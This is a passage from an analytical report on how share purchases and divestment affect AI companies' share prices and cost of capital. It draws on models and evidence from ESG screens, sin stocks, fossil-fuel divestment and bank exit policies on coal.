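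A donor who spends $10,000 has one hundred-thousandth of the foundation's effect. At an M of 1, she adds $10,000 to the company's value, or a ten-thousandth of a cent per share. Share prices normally move in whole cents, so her purchase will usually change nothing. Occasionally, her order will use up the last shares on offer at the current price, or persuade a fund to raise the price at which it will sell. A lasting rise of one cent across ten billion shares adds $100 million to the company's value. If she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, her expected effect is $10,000.

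The same reasoning works if funds ignore very small differences from their target price. Most small purchases would then have no effect, but one that pushed the price past the point where funds react would have a large effect, and no buyer knows in advance which purchase will do this. If a hundred thousand people each spend $10,000, they spend the same $1 billion as the foundation. If their purchases together move the price by ten cents, those purchases can't all have an expected effect of zero.

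Gabaix and Koijen treat a purchase's lasting effect on the price as proportional to its size, and a sale as having an equal effect in the opposite direction. While a large order is being carried out, however, its effect on the price is known to grow with the square root of its size, so small orders move the price more per dollar than large ones. Lasting effects can't follow this pattern, because a hundred thousand small buyers would then move the price about 316 times as far as one foundation spending the same total.

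## Turning a price change into a change in the cost of capital

Most research on divestment reports the change in a company's cost of capital, whereas M describes the change in its price. Both measure the same effect, so adding them together would count it twice. When converted to the same units, the best-known estimate of divestment's effect is about 18 times smaller than an M of 1 would predict.

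### From price to yearly return

If a share's payments to its owner grow at a steady rate for ever, its price is:

Price = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share will pay $4 next year, investors require a return of 9%, and the payments grow by 5% a year. The gap between the return and the growth rate is 4%, so the price is 4 ÷ 0.04, or $100. If a lasting increase in demand raises the price to $101 and the expected payments stay the same, the gap falls to 4 ÷ 101, or 3.96%. Investors now accept a return of 8.96%, 4 basis points less than before.

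A quick way to convert is to multiply the percentage change in price by the gap between the cost of capital and the expected growth rate. The gap is smaller for companies whose profits investors expect to grow fast. If it is 2%, a 1% rise in price lowers the cost of capital by only 2 basis points. No AI company will grow at a steady rate forever, so the 4% gap used to compare studies is a round number rather than an estimate for Nvidia or Google.

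The formula also assumes that the rise lasts. If investors expected a 1% rise to fade over five years, a buyer's annual return would be about 20 basis points lower during those years and unchanged afterwards.

At an M of 1, the foundation's $1 billion purchase in the previous section raises the share price by 0.025%. With a gap of 4%, that lowers the company's cost of capital by 0.1 basis points. This would raise the net present value of the $100 million data centre in the first section by about $900.

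### Where the 0.44 estimate comes from

Divestment raises a company's cost of capital because other investors have to bear the risk of owning it. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, built the first model of this effect across a whole market. When environmentally minded investors refuse to hold polluters' shares, the remaining investors each bear more of the risk. They accept it only at a lower share price, which gives them a higher expected return.

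Berk and van Binsbergen's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2025) reduces this effect to a short formula. Its model has two groups of shares, called clean and dirty, and two groups of investors, who are identical except that one group refuses to own dirty shares. All the investors like higher expected returns and dislike variance, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. A simplified version of the derivation has four steps.

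1. An investor who has chosen her portfolio well needs extra return on each holding in proportion to the risk it adds to the whole portfolio. American shares have historically returned about 6% a year more than safe investments. Dividing that premium by the variance of the market gives the price of risk.
2. Much of the risk in the targeted shares is also in other shares, because most companies suffer in a recession. An investor who buys more targeted shares can offset this common risk by selling some of her other shares. If ρ is the correlation between the two groups' returns, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the targeted shares' variance remains, and she needs extra pay only for that.
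3. Let V be the targeted shares' fraction of the market. Everyone starts with a fraction V of their wealth in these shares. When investors who own a fraction γ of all wealth sell, the others have to hold all the targeted shares, so each of them now has V ÷ (1 − γ) of her wealth in them. The increase is V × γ ÷ (1 − γ).
4. Multiplying this increase by the remaining variance and the price of risk gives the extra return that the remaining investors need. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, the variances cancel.

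The result is:

Rise in cost of capital ≈ 6% × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

In this version, the required return on the other shares doesn't change, because the investors who sell targeted shares want to buy exactly the other shares that everyone else wants to sell.

Berk and van Binsbergen used the FTSE4Good index, which selects American companies on social and environmental criteria. Companies in the wider FTSE index that didn't qualify made up 27% of its value, so V is 0.27. About 2% of the money in mutual funds was in ESG funds, so γ is 0.02. The two groups' returns had a correlation of 0.93 over five years, so investors need compensation for only 13.5% of the variance.

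Suppose all investors together have $100, including $27 of targeted shares. The investors who leave have $2, including 54 cents of targeted shares. The others buy those shares, so their holdings rise from 27 cents per dollar of wealth to about 27.6 cents. They can offset most of the added risk. The formula puts the extra return they need at 0.44 basis points.

Other inputs give larger but still modest figures. Berk and van Binsbergen got 10.6 basis points when they used the highest estimate of γ they could find, 33%. When they defined the targeted group as shares that no socially conscious mutual fund owned, V fell to 18%, the correlation fell to 0.8, and the effect was 0.79 of a basis point.

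They conclude that investors holding more than 80% of the market's wealth would have to divest to have a significant effect. By "significant" they mean a change of one percentage point in the cost of capital, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. In the formula this happens when γ is about 82%. This is a demanding standard, because with a gap of 4%, a lasting rise of one percentage point would cut a company's market value by a fifth, and a much smaller rise would make many projects unprofitable.

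Heinkel and colleagues found a lower threshold in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* because they asked a different question. In their model, a polluter can pay to clean up its business so that green investors will own its shares again, and it does so if the rise in its share price is worth more than the cost. This requires green investors to have more than 20% of the money, and at the time they had at most 10%. An AI company's equivalent of cleaning up would be to stop developing AI. The threshold for that could be far above 20%, and it has little bearing on whether a slightly higher share price leads the company to build slightly more.

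### A test with little power

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in real prices, using data from 2002 to 2021 to measure how a company's share price changed in the quarter when it entered or left FTSE4Good. Joining raised the price by 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At a gap of 4%, a rise of that size would lower the cost of capital by about one basis point. They also found no clear difference in average returns between companies inside and outside the index.

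This result is only weak evidence against a high M. The largest fund that follows the index, the Vanguard FTSE Social Index Fund, had $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion. If clean companies made up 73% of that, the fund owned about 0.03% of each one. If M were 1, joining the index would then raise a company's price by about 0.03%, which is much less than the test could detect.

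Other ESG index funds may have bought some of the same shares. Together they had about $200 billion in assets, equal to roughly 0.55% of the clean companies' market value. Even if all of them had followed FTSE4Good exactly, an M of 1 would mean a rise of 0.55%, so the measured 0.24% would imply an M of about 0.4. The test is good evidence that small ESG funds have had small effects, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect per dollar.

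### AI companies as the targeted group

FTSE4Good included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, so the original calculation counted some of the biggest AI investors as clean. Treating AI companies as the targeted group changes two of the calculation's inputs.

Their share of the market is larger. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) puts 41 AI-related companies at 48.68% of the S&P 500, using a broad definition that includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. A narrower group of five companies makes up about 23% of the index. *32万亿美元市值背后* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's analysis, puts Nvidia at about 8% and Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Tesla together at about 15%.

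The correlation is harder to choose. AI companies have more in common with each other than companies that failed an ESG screen do, so their returns could differ more from the rest of the market's. But power producers, turbine makers and uranium miners now rise and fall with AI shares too, which raises the correlation. The table uses Berk and van Binsbergen's two values and a lower one, all of which are assumptions rather than measurements of AI shares.

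| Targeted group | Share of market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital if 2% of wealth leaves | Equivalent fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's dirty shares | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points | 0.11% |
| Five large AI companies | 23% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.10% |
| Five large AI companies | 23% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.25% |
| 41 AI-related companies | 49% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.20% |
| 41 AI-related companies | 49% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.54% |
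| 41 AI-related companies | 49% | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.96% |

Investors who avoid AI companies today probably hold far less than 2% of all wealth, so these figures are for comparison with the original. If investors with 2% of all wealth instead doubled their holdings of AI shares, the cost of capital would fall by the same amounts.

Lowering the correlation from 0.93 to 0.8 matters more than doubling the size of the group, because the share of the variance that investors can't offset rises from 13.5% to 36%. If AI shares are 1.3 times as volatile as the market, their variance is 1.69 times as high, which would raise the estimate from 2.2 basis points to 3.7. *The Price of Permission* (2026) models markets where some investors' rules forbid certain assets. In that model, the required return likewise rises with an asset's supply and variance, and falls as more investors are allowed to hold it.

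### Why an M of 1 gives a larger answer

Suppose again that investors with 2% of all wealth sell their shares in a sector. They are selling 2% of the sector, so if M is 1, its price falls by about 2%. With a gap of 4%, its cost of capital rises by 8 basis points, compared with 0.44 basis points in Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation. At the same gap, a rise of 0.44 basis points corresponds to a price fall of 0.11%, so the M in their model is only about 0.055, which is below nearly all the measured values.

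The difference comes from an assumption about who buys the shares. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, everyone who isn't boycotting the shares will buy more of them for a slightly higher return. Van Binsbergen argues that clean and dirty shares move together so closely that some investors will hold more dirty ones "for almost no inducement". A well-diversified investor who pays attention and is free to trade should behave this way, but many shareholders don't.

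*The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) adds passive investors, who own every company in proportion to its market value and so hold the same fraction of each. If a green investor sells an oil company's shares, passive investors don't buy them, because that would raise their fraction of that company above the rest, so only active investors can buy. If half of all investors are passive, a quarter are active and a quarter are green, prices are almost the same as in a market split equally between active and green investors.

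In Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, this means replacing 1 − γ, the wealth of everyone who hasn't left, with the wealth of those willing to trade. If investors willing to trade hold only a tenth of the remaining wealth, the effect grows tenfold, from 0.44 to 4.4 basis points.

Cheng and colleagues simulate a market of 500 companies in which green investors drop the five worst polluters each year for ten years. When green investors hold 5% of the market and half of the rest of the market is passive, the worst polluters' cost of capital rises by 1–2 basis points. When green investors hold 15% and nine-tenths of the rest is passive, the polluters' cost of capital rises by 18–24 basis points and their share prices fall by 2.8–6.3%. That is a rise of 4 to 7 basis points for each 1% fall in price, so the simple conversion is about right even in a more complicated model.

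A figure of 90% may not be realistic. Index funds owned about 16% of American shares at the end of 2021. Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon, whose work Cheng and colleagues cite, used trading volumes around index changes to estimate that investors who track an index owned about twice that share. The figure gets close to 90% only if it also includes active managers who stay close to an index and owners who rarely trade.

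Cheng and colleagues favour the high figure partly because it makes their model fit the evidence on prices. With a passive share of nine-tenths, each dollar that moves into green shares raises their total value by 20 to 53 cents, compared with 4 to 10 cents when the share is half. Van der Beck's estimate from real flows is 70 cents. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses the size of the price effect to infer how few investors are willing to trade, then uses that to explain the price effect. The estimates of M come from real purchases, though, so they don't depend on this explanation being correct.

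For AI companies, the explanation doesn't have to be extreme. In the modified formula, M reaches 1 for Berk and van Binsbergen's dirty shares only if the investors willing to trade hold as little as about 5.5% of all wealth. For the 41 AI-related companies, with a correlation of 0.8, M reaches 1 if those investors hold about 26%. The AI group is so large, and has so much risk of its own, that investors would need a noticeable discount to buy more of it even in a fairly active market.

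None of this shows that M is exactly 1. If index trackers own a third of the market and everyone else trades freely, the same calculation for the AI group gives an M of about 0.4. In work with David and Opp, Van Binsbergen has also argued that some methods make investors look slower to trade than they are. Still, studies of actual purchases mostly support values of M several times higher than 0.055, and the FTSE4Good test is too weak to outweigh them. For a 2% exit from AI shares, 8 basis points is a better central estimate than 0.44.

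### Other reasons the effect could be larger

Companies in one industry can share a risk that few others have. When Cheng and colleagues add to their model a climate risk that mostly affects heavy polluters, active investors require a higher return to buy these companies' shares, because the shares can all fall together. A small climate risk increases the effect on the worst polluters from 18–24 basis points to 22–30. If climate shocks to these companies are about 30% as large as ordinary business-cycle shocks, the effect is 93–136 basis points.

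AI companies share a risk like this. In November 2026, fears that newly elected Democrats would slow data centre construction led to a broad sell-off in American shares. According to 凤凰网, the losses spread to Asia, where Seoul's exchange temporarily halted trading and Tokyo and Taipei entered bear markets. Such a risk lowers the correlation between AI shares and shares in less exposed companies, so an estimate that uses a low correlation already partly accounts for it. The spread of the losses also shows how hard it can be to find shares that AI doesn't affect.

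A company's size matters in a similar way. When Cheng and colleagues simulate a single polluter four times as large as usual, its price falls by 7.4–12.6%, instead of 2.8–6.3%, because active investors have to put so much of their money into one company. Nvidia is about 40 times as large as the average S&P 500 company. The simulation doesn't test a size difference that large, but it gives a reason to doubt that the effect disappears for giant companies.

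A small change in the cost of capital may also come with a large change in investment. *How Effective Are Portfolio Mandates?* (Favilukis, Garlappi and Uppal, 2024) points out that Berk and van Binsbergen's model holds companies' output fixed, so extra demand for shares can only change prices. In reality, companies can respond to that demand by raising money and building more.

Their example has two equally good sectors, green and brown, each with half of the economy's capital. New rules then require half of all investors to put 75% of their money into green companies. If the other investors didn't react, the green sector's share would rise from 50% to 62.5%. But green shares become a little more expensive, so the other investors move some of their money to brown companies. If the green sector's share ends up at 56.25%, half of the intended shift remains.

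How much of the intended shift in capital remains after other investors respond depends on returns to scale, meaning how a sector's output grows with its capital. If doubling a sector's capital doubles its output, the return on capital there stays the same however much investors put in. Other investors then have no reason to move their money, so the whole shift remains even though the cost of capital doesn't change. In a fuller model that Favilukis and colleagues fit to the American economy, at least half of the intended shift remains, while the cost of capital barely changes.

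In terms of this report's formula, their model allows M to be low while k is high. Companies that expand readily when demand for their shares rises will keep the price from rising far, so a researcher who looked only at the price would think the purchase had done little.

This argument is weaker for AI in the short run, because a shortage of chips or electricity makes each additional data centre harder to build. It is stronger over a decade, when suppliers can build more factories and power stations. Most measured values of M come from price changes over days or months, before companies have had much time to respond. Combining one of these values with a k measured over many years could therefore overstate the final effect on the share price, even if it gets the effect on investment roughly right.

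### Whether small sales are nearly free

Even a small effect on a company could be worth having if it costs the investor almost nothing. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about harmful companies in general. He argued that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective for its cost, and that many people should therefore reduce their holdings. He also suggested making divestment cheaper through funds that would bet against harmful companies while buying similar ones.

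Suppose an investor in the model has $1 million and holds the whole market, so $490,000 is in the 41 AI-related companies. If she has chosen her portfolio well and sells a few AI shares, the drop in her risk almost makes up for the drop in her expected return. The remaining loss comes from being less diversified. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.1% of her wealth per year, multiplied by the square of the fraction she moves. Her effect on the companies grows only in proportion to the sale.

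| AI shares she sells | Yearly cost to her | Fall in the companies' value if M is 0.27, as in Berk and van Binsbergen's model | Fall if M is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 | $2,700 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $108 | $27,000 | $100,000 |
| $490,000 | $2,590 | $132,000 | $490,000 |

Christiano is right about how the trade-off scales, even in the model that sceptics of divestment use. Selling 49 times as much has 49 times the effect but costs the seller about 2,400 times as much. The correlation between AI shares and other shares doesn't change how the effect compares with the cost. If the correlation is high, selling AI shares affects the companies less but also costs the seller less, and the two changes cancel.

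The table leaves out costs proportional to the sale, especially tax. If $8,000 of the $10,000 is taxable profit and the rate is 20%, she owes $1,600, which makes the $1 irrelevant. Someone deciding whether to buy AI shares doesn't have this problem. An Anthropic employee with nearly all her wealth in one company would reduce her risk by diversifying, which may leave her better off even before she counts any effect on AI.

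Hauke Hillebrandt, who had written a report on impact investing with John Halstead, gave four reasons for rejecting Christiano's conclusion. The first was that divestment doesn't change share prices much. This is a claim about M, and the evidence is mostly against it, at least on the effect per dollar.

Hillebrandt then made the war-chest argument, that production would hardly change even if the price did. The model can't be used to test this, because it covers the effect on the cost of capital but not the effect on production. He also cited the Modigliani–Miller theorem, which holds that under ideal conditions a company's value doesn't depend on how it divides its funding between debt and shares. The theorem gives him little support, because it is about the mix of funding, and a company can still find fewer projects worthwhile when investors demand a higher return on all of it.

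His next objection was that Christiano considered only the first dollar sold, while costs rise as an investor sells more. He added that a divestment fund would be expensive to set up and appeal to few people. Costs also rise in the model, where selling the last $10,000 of AI shares costs the example investor about $105 a year, compared with $1 for the first $10,000. The objection is a good argument against expecting a divestment movement to shut down an industry. It has less force against one person trimming her portfolio, because she needs to know only what her own sale costs and achieves.

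Finally, Hillebrandt thought the money would do more good elsewhere. He doubted Christiano's suggestion that an investor could give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5, but he assumed a ratio of ten to one for the sake of argument. The fossil fuel industry has revenue of about $10 trillion a year, so at that ratio shutting it down would cost investors about $1 trillion, which he would rather spend on clean energy research. He added that if such ratios were possible, companies could dominate a market by betting against their rivals' shares.

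The ratio is less strange than Hillebrandt suggests. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, someone who sells all her AI shares costs the companies about twice what she loses, with both measured per year. If she sells less than two-fifths of them, the ratio is above five to one. If M is 1, the ratio is above seven to one even if she sells everything. But these are losses of market value. Christiano's claim was about output, so it also requires companies to respond to their share price, and Hillebrandt's second objection still stands.

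The favourable ratio also doesn't make attacks on rivals practical. To lower the value of a $4 trillion company by 1% when M is 1, a competitor would have to bet $40 billion against it. A much smaller bet would do no noticeable harm, and the full $40 billion would put the competitor itself in danger.

Hillebrandt preferred mission hedging, in which a donor holds a harmful industry's shares as a hedge. This conflicts with Christiano's argument less than it seems to in the exchange. A donor who has chosen the best size for her hedge without considering her effect on the companies loses very little by selling a small part of it. Her ideal holding is therefore slightly smaller once she considers that effect. How much smaller depends on k and on how bad she thinks it is for AI to arrive sooner.

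## Checking the estimate against past boycotts and divestment

If M is about 1, a boycott by investors who own 5% of an industry should lower its share prices by about 5%. Berk and van Binsbergen's model, with the inputs they used for companies that failed an ethical screen, implies a fall of about 0.3%. Most past boycotts involved too few shares to help in choosing between these predictions.

### South Africa

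In the 1980s, campaigners pressed American investors to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the decade, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan, examined how markets reacted to news of sanctions laws, shareholder pressure and companies' decisions to leave South Africa. It found that these events had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

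Their main explanation is that the companies did so little business in South Africa. If a company earns 1% of its profit there, losing all of it takes about 1% off the company's value, which is hard to detect among ordinary price movements. Halstead (2019), then head of applied research at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, points out that the sales of shares were also small in both the South African and the tobacco campaigns. If colleges that owned 0.5% of a company sold their shares over several years, the price would fall by only 0.5% with an M of 1, and a study of reactions to announcements would almost certainly miss it.

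Teoh and her co-authors also suggest that the boycott mostly moved shares from socially responsible investors to more indifferent ones. Any sale on an exchange moves shares to a willing buyer, and we still don't know how far the price had to fall before the indifferent investors would buy. The South African case is good evidence that a famous campaign can have very little financial effect, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect per dollar.

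### Alcohol, tobacco and gambling

Some investors have refused to own alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies for decades, so any effect on prices has had time to build up. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) identified 193 such companies listed in the United States between 1926 and 2006 and compared these "sin stocks" with similar companies, such as hotels, restaurants, and makers of food and soft drinks.

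Institutions owned about 23% of the average sin company, compared with 28% of similar companies. The gap came from investors such as pension funds and universities, which have to worry about public opinion. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers (including hedge funds) did not own less of sin companies than of similar ones.

From 1965 to 2006, sin stocks returned 0.26 percentage points a month more than the comparison group, or about 3 percentage points a year, after adjusting for four factors known to predict returns. Their prices were also 15–20% lower relative to measures such as the company's accounting value.

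If the missing 5% of institutional ownership caused the whole price difference, M would be 3 or 4, well above the range of 0.3 to 2 that most other evidence supports. That estimate is probably too high. Some individuals also avoid tobacco shares, and institutions without such objections may have bought more than usual, so the boycott could have moved more than 5% of the shares. Investors may also have paid less because they expected lawsuits.

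Berk and van Binsbergen's formula has the opposite problem. Alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies made up about 2.5% of the American market on average, and about 12% of professionally managed money had some kind of social screen in 2001. With those inputs, the formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of at most 2 basis points a year, even if sin stocks' returns had nothing in common with the rest of the market's. The measured premium is roughly 150 times that. Either far fewer investors are willing to step in than the model assumes, or most of the premium has another cause. (Hong and Kacperczyk did get a good match from a model adapted from Heinkel and colleagues, so the choice of model and inputs matters a lot.)

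Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, instead attribute the high returns of sin stocks to high profitability and low investment, each of which has tended to go with high returns whatever a company sells. Between 1963 and 2016, American alcohol, tobacco and weapons shares beat the market by 0.47% a month after adjusting for market risk. When Blitz and Fabozzi also adjusted for profitability and investment, the remaining premium was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Europe it became slightly negative, and in Japan there was no significant premium even before this adjustment.

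*Shunned Stocks and Market States* (Han, Li and Onishchenko, 2021) reaches a different conclusion. Using Hong and Kacperczyk's three industries and data from 1963 to 2018, it finds a premium of 43 basis points a month after adjusting for seven factors. The premium grew after 2009, as ethical investing became more popular. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers) also finds a boycott premium, which varies with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors. That premium remains after accounting for lawsuits and thin trading.

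Part of the disagreement may come from which companies each side counts and how it weights them. Blitz and Fabozzi's longest American series includes weapons but not gambling, and weights companies by market value. Hong and Kacperczyk's main portfolio gives a small casino the same weight as a large tobacco company. A boycott could easily affect the casino more, which would make Hong and Kacperczyk's result less relevant to Microsoft.

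Adjusting for profitability and investment is also debatable, because it could remove some of the boycott's own effect. A boycott that raises a company's cost of capital should lead it to invest less and keep only its more profitable projects. But a cigarette company has loyal customers and little to build, so it would probably be profitable and invest little even without a boycott. The two explanations are very hard to separate because investors didn't leave these industries all at once. The evidence from sin stocks is compatible with both an M near zero and an M above 3, so it shouldn't change the central value of 1 much.

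### Fossil-fuel shares

Studies of fossil-fuel divestment can do better, because researchers can often see when investors sold. *The effects of mutual fund decarbonization on stock prices and carbon emissions* (Rohleder, Wilkens and Zink, 2022) measures the selling pressure on each company using the trades by which mutual funds reduced their portfolios' carbon emissions. The funds were European and American, according to *Equity portfolio divestment leads to lower CO2 emissions* (Klein, Rohleder and colleagues, 2021). Heavy selling caused a lasting drop in share prices, and the companies whose prices fell later cut their emissions relative to companies the funds had not sold.

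The lower emissions suggest that managers notice when investors leave. But a company can respond by cutting its emissions, which might bring the investors back, or by selling its most polluting plants. Green and Vallee, whose work on banks is discussed below, cite a study in which companies under such pressure sold polluting plants and the pollution continued under the new owners. Neither response means the company invested less overall.

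*The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*, by Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues, covers 176 funds that mostly follow ESG indexes. Between 2013 and 2022, these funds dropped companies from their portfolios 45,397 times. When more funds sold the same company in the same quarter, its returns were lower, and the loss did not reverse over the next five quarters. Its cost of capital also rose, though more slowly, especially for debt.

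These lower returns don't contradict the higher returns on tobacco shares. A boycott hurts whoever owns the shares when the price falls, and only later buyers earn the higher returns. The bigger problem is that so many funds may have sold at once because of bad news about the company. An index may drop a company after a scandal or an accident that would have lowered its share price even if no ESG fund owned it. The estimate includes statistical controls, but it may still overstate the effect of the sales.

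Other researchers have studied divestment pledges rather than trades. Max Carpendale summarises two of these studies in a report for Animal Ask, which advises animal charities. In one, Truzaar Dordi and Olaf Weber looked at the share prices of 200 fossil-fuel companies around 24 divestment announcements. Prices fell afterwards, but other news made it impossible to judge the effect beyond ten days. A pledge usually comes before most of the selling, so a quick fall may reflect what investors expect to follow, including new regulation.

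In the other study, Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues compared countries. For each 1% of a country's managed money that investors pledged to keep out of fossil fuels, fossil-fuel companies in that country raised 0.11% less debt. Countries with many pledges may also have stricter climate policies, which would discourage lenders even without the pledges.

The total assets of institutions that pledge to divest are a poor guide to how much they sell. By 2022, more than 1,500 institutions had made fossil-fuel divestment pledges, and their combined $40 trillion included everything they owned. Gehricke and colleagues cite an estimate that investors reduced their ownership of high-emission companies by only 1.2% between 2007 and 2020. If that means 1.2% of the companies' shares, an M of 1 would lower their prices by about 1.2% and, at a gap of 4%, raise their cost of capital by about 5 basis points.

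Halstead compared $11 trillion of divestment with an oil and gas industry worth more than $4 trillion, and suggested that the campaign might be near a tipping point where it would start to affect prices. He seems to have taken the $11 trillion headline figure at face value. Investors can't withdraw that much from an industry that size, so most of the figure must be other assets. The measured values of M also don't require a tipping point for divestment to affect prices.

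### Banks that stopped financing coal

The largest effects in this literature come from lenders. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found 82 banks that adopted policies between 2014 and 2021 against financing coal. These banks had previously supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt.

Green and Vallee scored each policy from 0 to 1 according to how many kinds of coal financing it forbids. The Japanese bank MUFG scores 0.14, because its policy rules out only new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays scores 0.93, because it also phases out loans to companies that get much of their revenue from coal.

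They then measured how exposed each of 486 coal companies was, based on which banks had financed it from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed. A company that had raised half its debt through Barclays and half through banks without a policy would have an exposure of about 0.47. They mainly compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, so a national fall in demand for coal can't explain the results.

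Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher raised about 20% less debt a year. The effect was larger for small companies and for those that did little besides coal. Green and Vallee found no clear sign that other banks replaced the lost lending, or that the companies sold new shares instead. Exposed companies' total assets also shrank.

After 2015, a coal power station whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure to bank exit policies was 41% more likely to close in a given year than one whose owner had none. If 2% of unexposed plants closed each year, about 2.8% of the exposed plants would close. Exposure didn't predict closures before 2015. Green and Vallee's working paper put the total reduction in emissions at about one gigaton, but the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers this to 0.62 gigatons.

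Five banks account for most of the statistical weight behind the borrowing result. If those banks' clients were already in trouble for some other reason, the estimate could be wrong, although Green and Vallee found no sign of this in the companies' earlier borrowing. Borrowing also fell mainly among mining companies, while the plants that closed were power stations. Many of the policies allow electricity companies to borrow to build something cleaner, so some owners may have closed coal plants because other projects were easier to finance, rather than because they had run out of money.

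Other studies of lenders, which Green and Vallee summarise, found much less.

| What the lenders did | Result |
|---|---|
| Adopted policies against mountaintop-removal mining | No detected fall in their lending to the miners |
| Dropped certain borrowers under pressure from the US Justice Department ("Operation Choke Point") | The borrowers fully replaced the lost credit |
| Made broad climate commitments | They withdrew no more than other banks |
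| Joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets emissions goals | Some borrowers had more trouble raising money, but emissions didn't fall |
| Adopted policies against financing coal | Exposed companies borrowed less and closed more plants |

In some of these cases, the banks didn't really withdraw. In Operation Choke Point they did, but few banks took part, so borrowers could go elsewhere. By contrast, banks supplying most of the coal industry's debt had adopted coal policies, and banks mostly followed them.

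### Why lost loans can matter more than sold shares

A loan puts money into the company, so f is 1, as it is in a funding round. If a bank refuses to lend, the company must find the money elsewhere or do without it, whereas it loses no cash when a shareholder sells on an exchange.

Lenders can also be hard to replace. A bank that has worked with a company for years knows things a new lender would have to learn, and loans for a particular power station often come from banks in the same region. Shareholders are easier to replace because they need no such relationship with the company, and almost anyone with a brokerage account can buy their shares.

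Coal companies also depend unusually heavily on loans. A mine or a power station costs a great deal before it earns anything, then takes decades to pay back. Carpendale cites an estimate that oil and gas companies get 9.5 times as much financing from debt as from shares. A company that can pay for its projects out of profits is much less vulnerable when lenders or investors refuse to fund it.

Gehricke and colleagues describe a 2022 comparison by Robert Eccles and others that fits this pattern. Companies in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons and fossil fuels had no significant disadvantage in their valuations or in the cost of selling new shares, but they paid more for new debt.

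### The argument from stigma

Many campaigners hope that publicly refusing to invest in an industry will make it disreputable, so that customers, suppliers and talented workers avoid it and politicians find it easier to regulate. They don't expect divestment to work through prices. A member of the group Fossil Free UCLA, for example, described it as a political tool rather than an economic one, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2014).

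People who make this argument usually cite a 2013 study by Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, which Carpendale summarises. In their account, religious and public groups divest first, then universities and public institutions, and finally the wider market. They also found that new laws against the industry reliably followed large divestment campaigns.

As Carpendale points out, the laws might have passed anyway. Public anger about smoking could lead a university to sell tobacco shares and a legislature to restrict advertising, without the sale causing the restriction. The study's comparison of the Russian oil company Rosneft with ExxonMobil is weaker still. In 2013 Rosneft was worth $88 billion and ExxonMobil $407 billion, although they produced similar amounts of oil. The study attributes the difference to the stigma of Rosneft's poor corporate governance, but poor governance is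 itself a good reason to pay less for a company.

Companies seem to take the threat of divestment somewhat seriously. Shell warned in its 2017 annual report that divestment could hurt its share price and its access to the stock market. This is modest evidence at best, since annual reports list nearly everything that might go wrong.

Halstead accepts that divestment campaigns have coincided with stricter regulation, but doubts that they are the most effective way to get it. He argues that someone who wants to raise awareness could fund advocacy directly. When Nathan Labenz, the moderator of his 2019 talk, asked whether a statement might carry more weight with money behind it, Halstead still preferred paying for advocacy. Carpendale reaches a similar conclusion about factory farming, because other campaigns also stigmatise the industry and have better evidence of direct effects.

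This is a strong objection to spending a charity's budget on a divestment campaign. It matters less to an investor who is choosing what to own anyway, since giving up a few shares may cost her very little. But she has to tell people about her decision to create any stigma. If she quietly leaves Nvidia out of her portfolio, her only effect is the one in the formula. None of these studies measures whether stigma matters more for an AI developer than for a cigarette maker. It might, because AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom already have doubts about the industry.

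### Applying the evidence to AI

Most shunned companies were mature businesses that needed little new money from shareholders. Consistent with this, Blitz and Fabozzi found that sin stocks behaved like the shares of profitable companies that invest little. A cigarette company that sells no new shares can operate for a long time with a low share price. AI developers are growing fast and raising money to do it, as Anthropic did in its IPO. A low share price would hurt them more, so the lack of visible harm to tobacco companies is weak evidence that share prices matter little to AI developers.

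The coal results are a better guide for some AI companies than for others. A small company that borrows to build each data centre resembles the small, specialised coal companies that Green and Vallee found most vulnerable. Microsoft and Google have large profits from other businesses, so they are more like the diversified companies, whose borrowing was affected less. Another difference is that investors have recently competed to fund the leading AI developers, whereas coal companies lost banks that had supplied most of their debt.

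The coal withdrawal's effect per dollar also doesn't apply to a single donor's investment. When only a few lenders leave, as in Operation Choke Point, others can replace them and the effect is close to zero, but when most leave, each remaining lender matters a great deal. An extra investor in a popular AI company can likewise be replaced, so her effect is close to zero even though f is close to 1 for her purchase. Share prices are different, because the evidence on M suggests that small trades move them roughly in proportion to the size of the trade.

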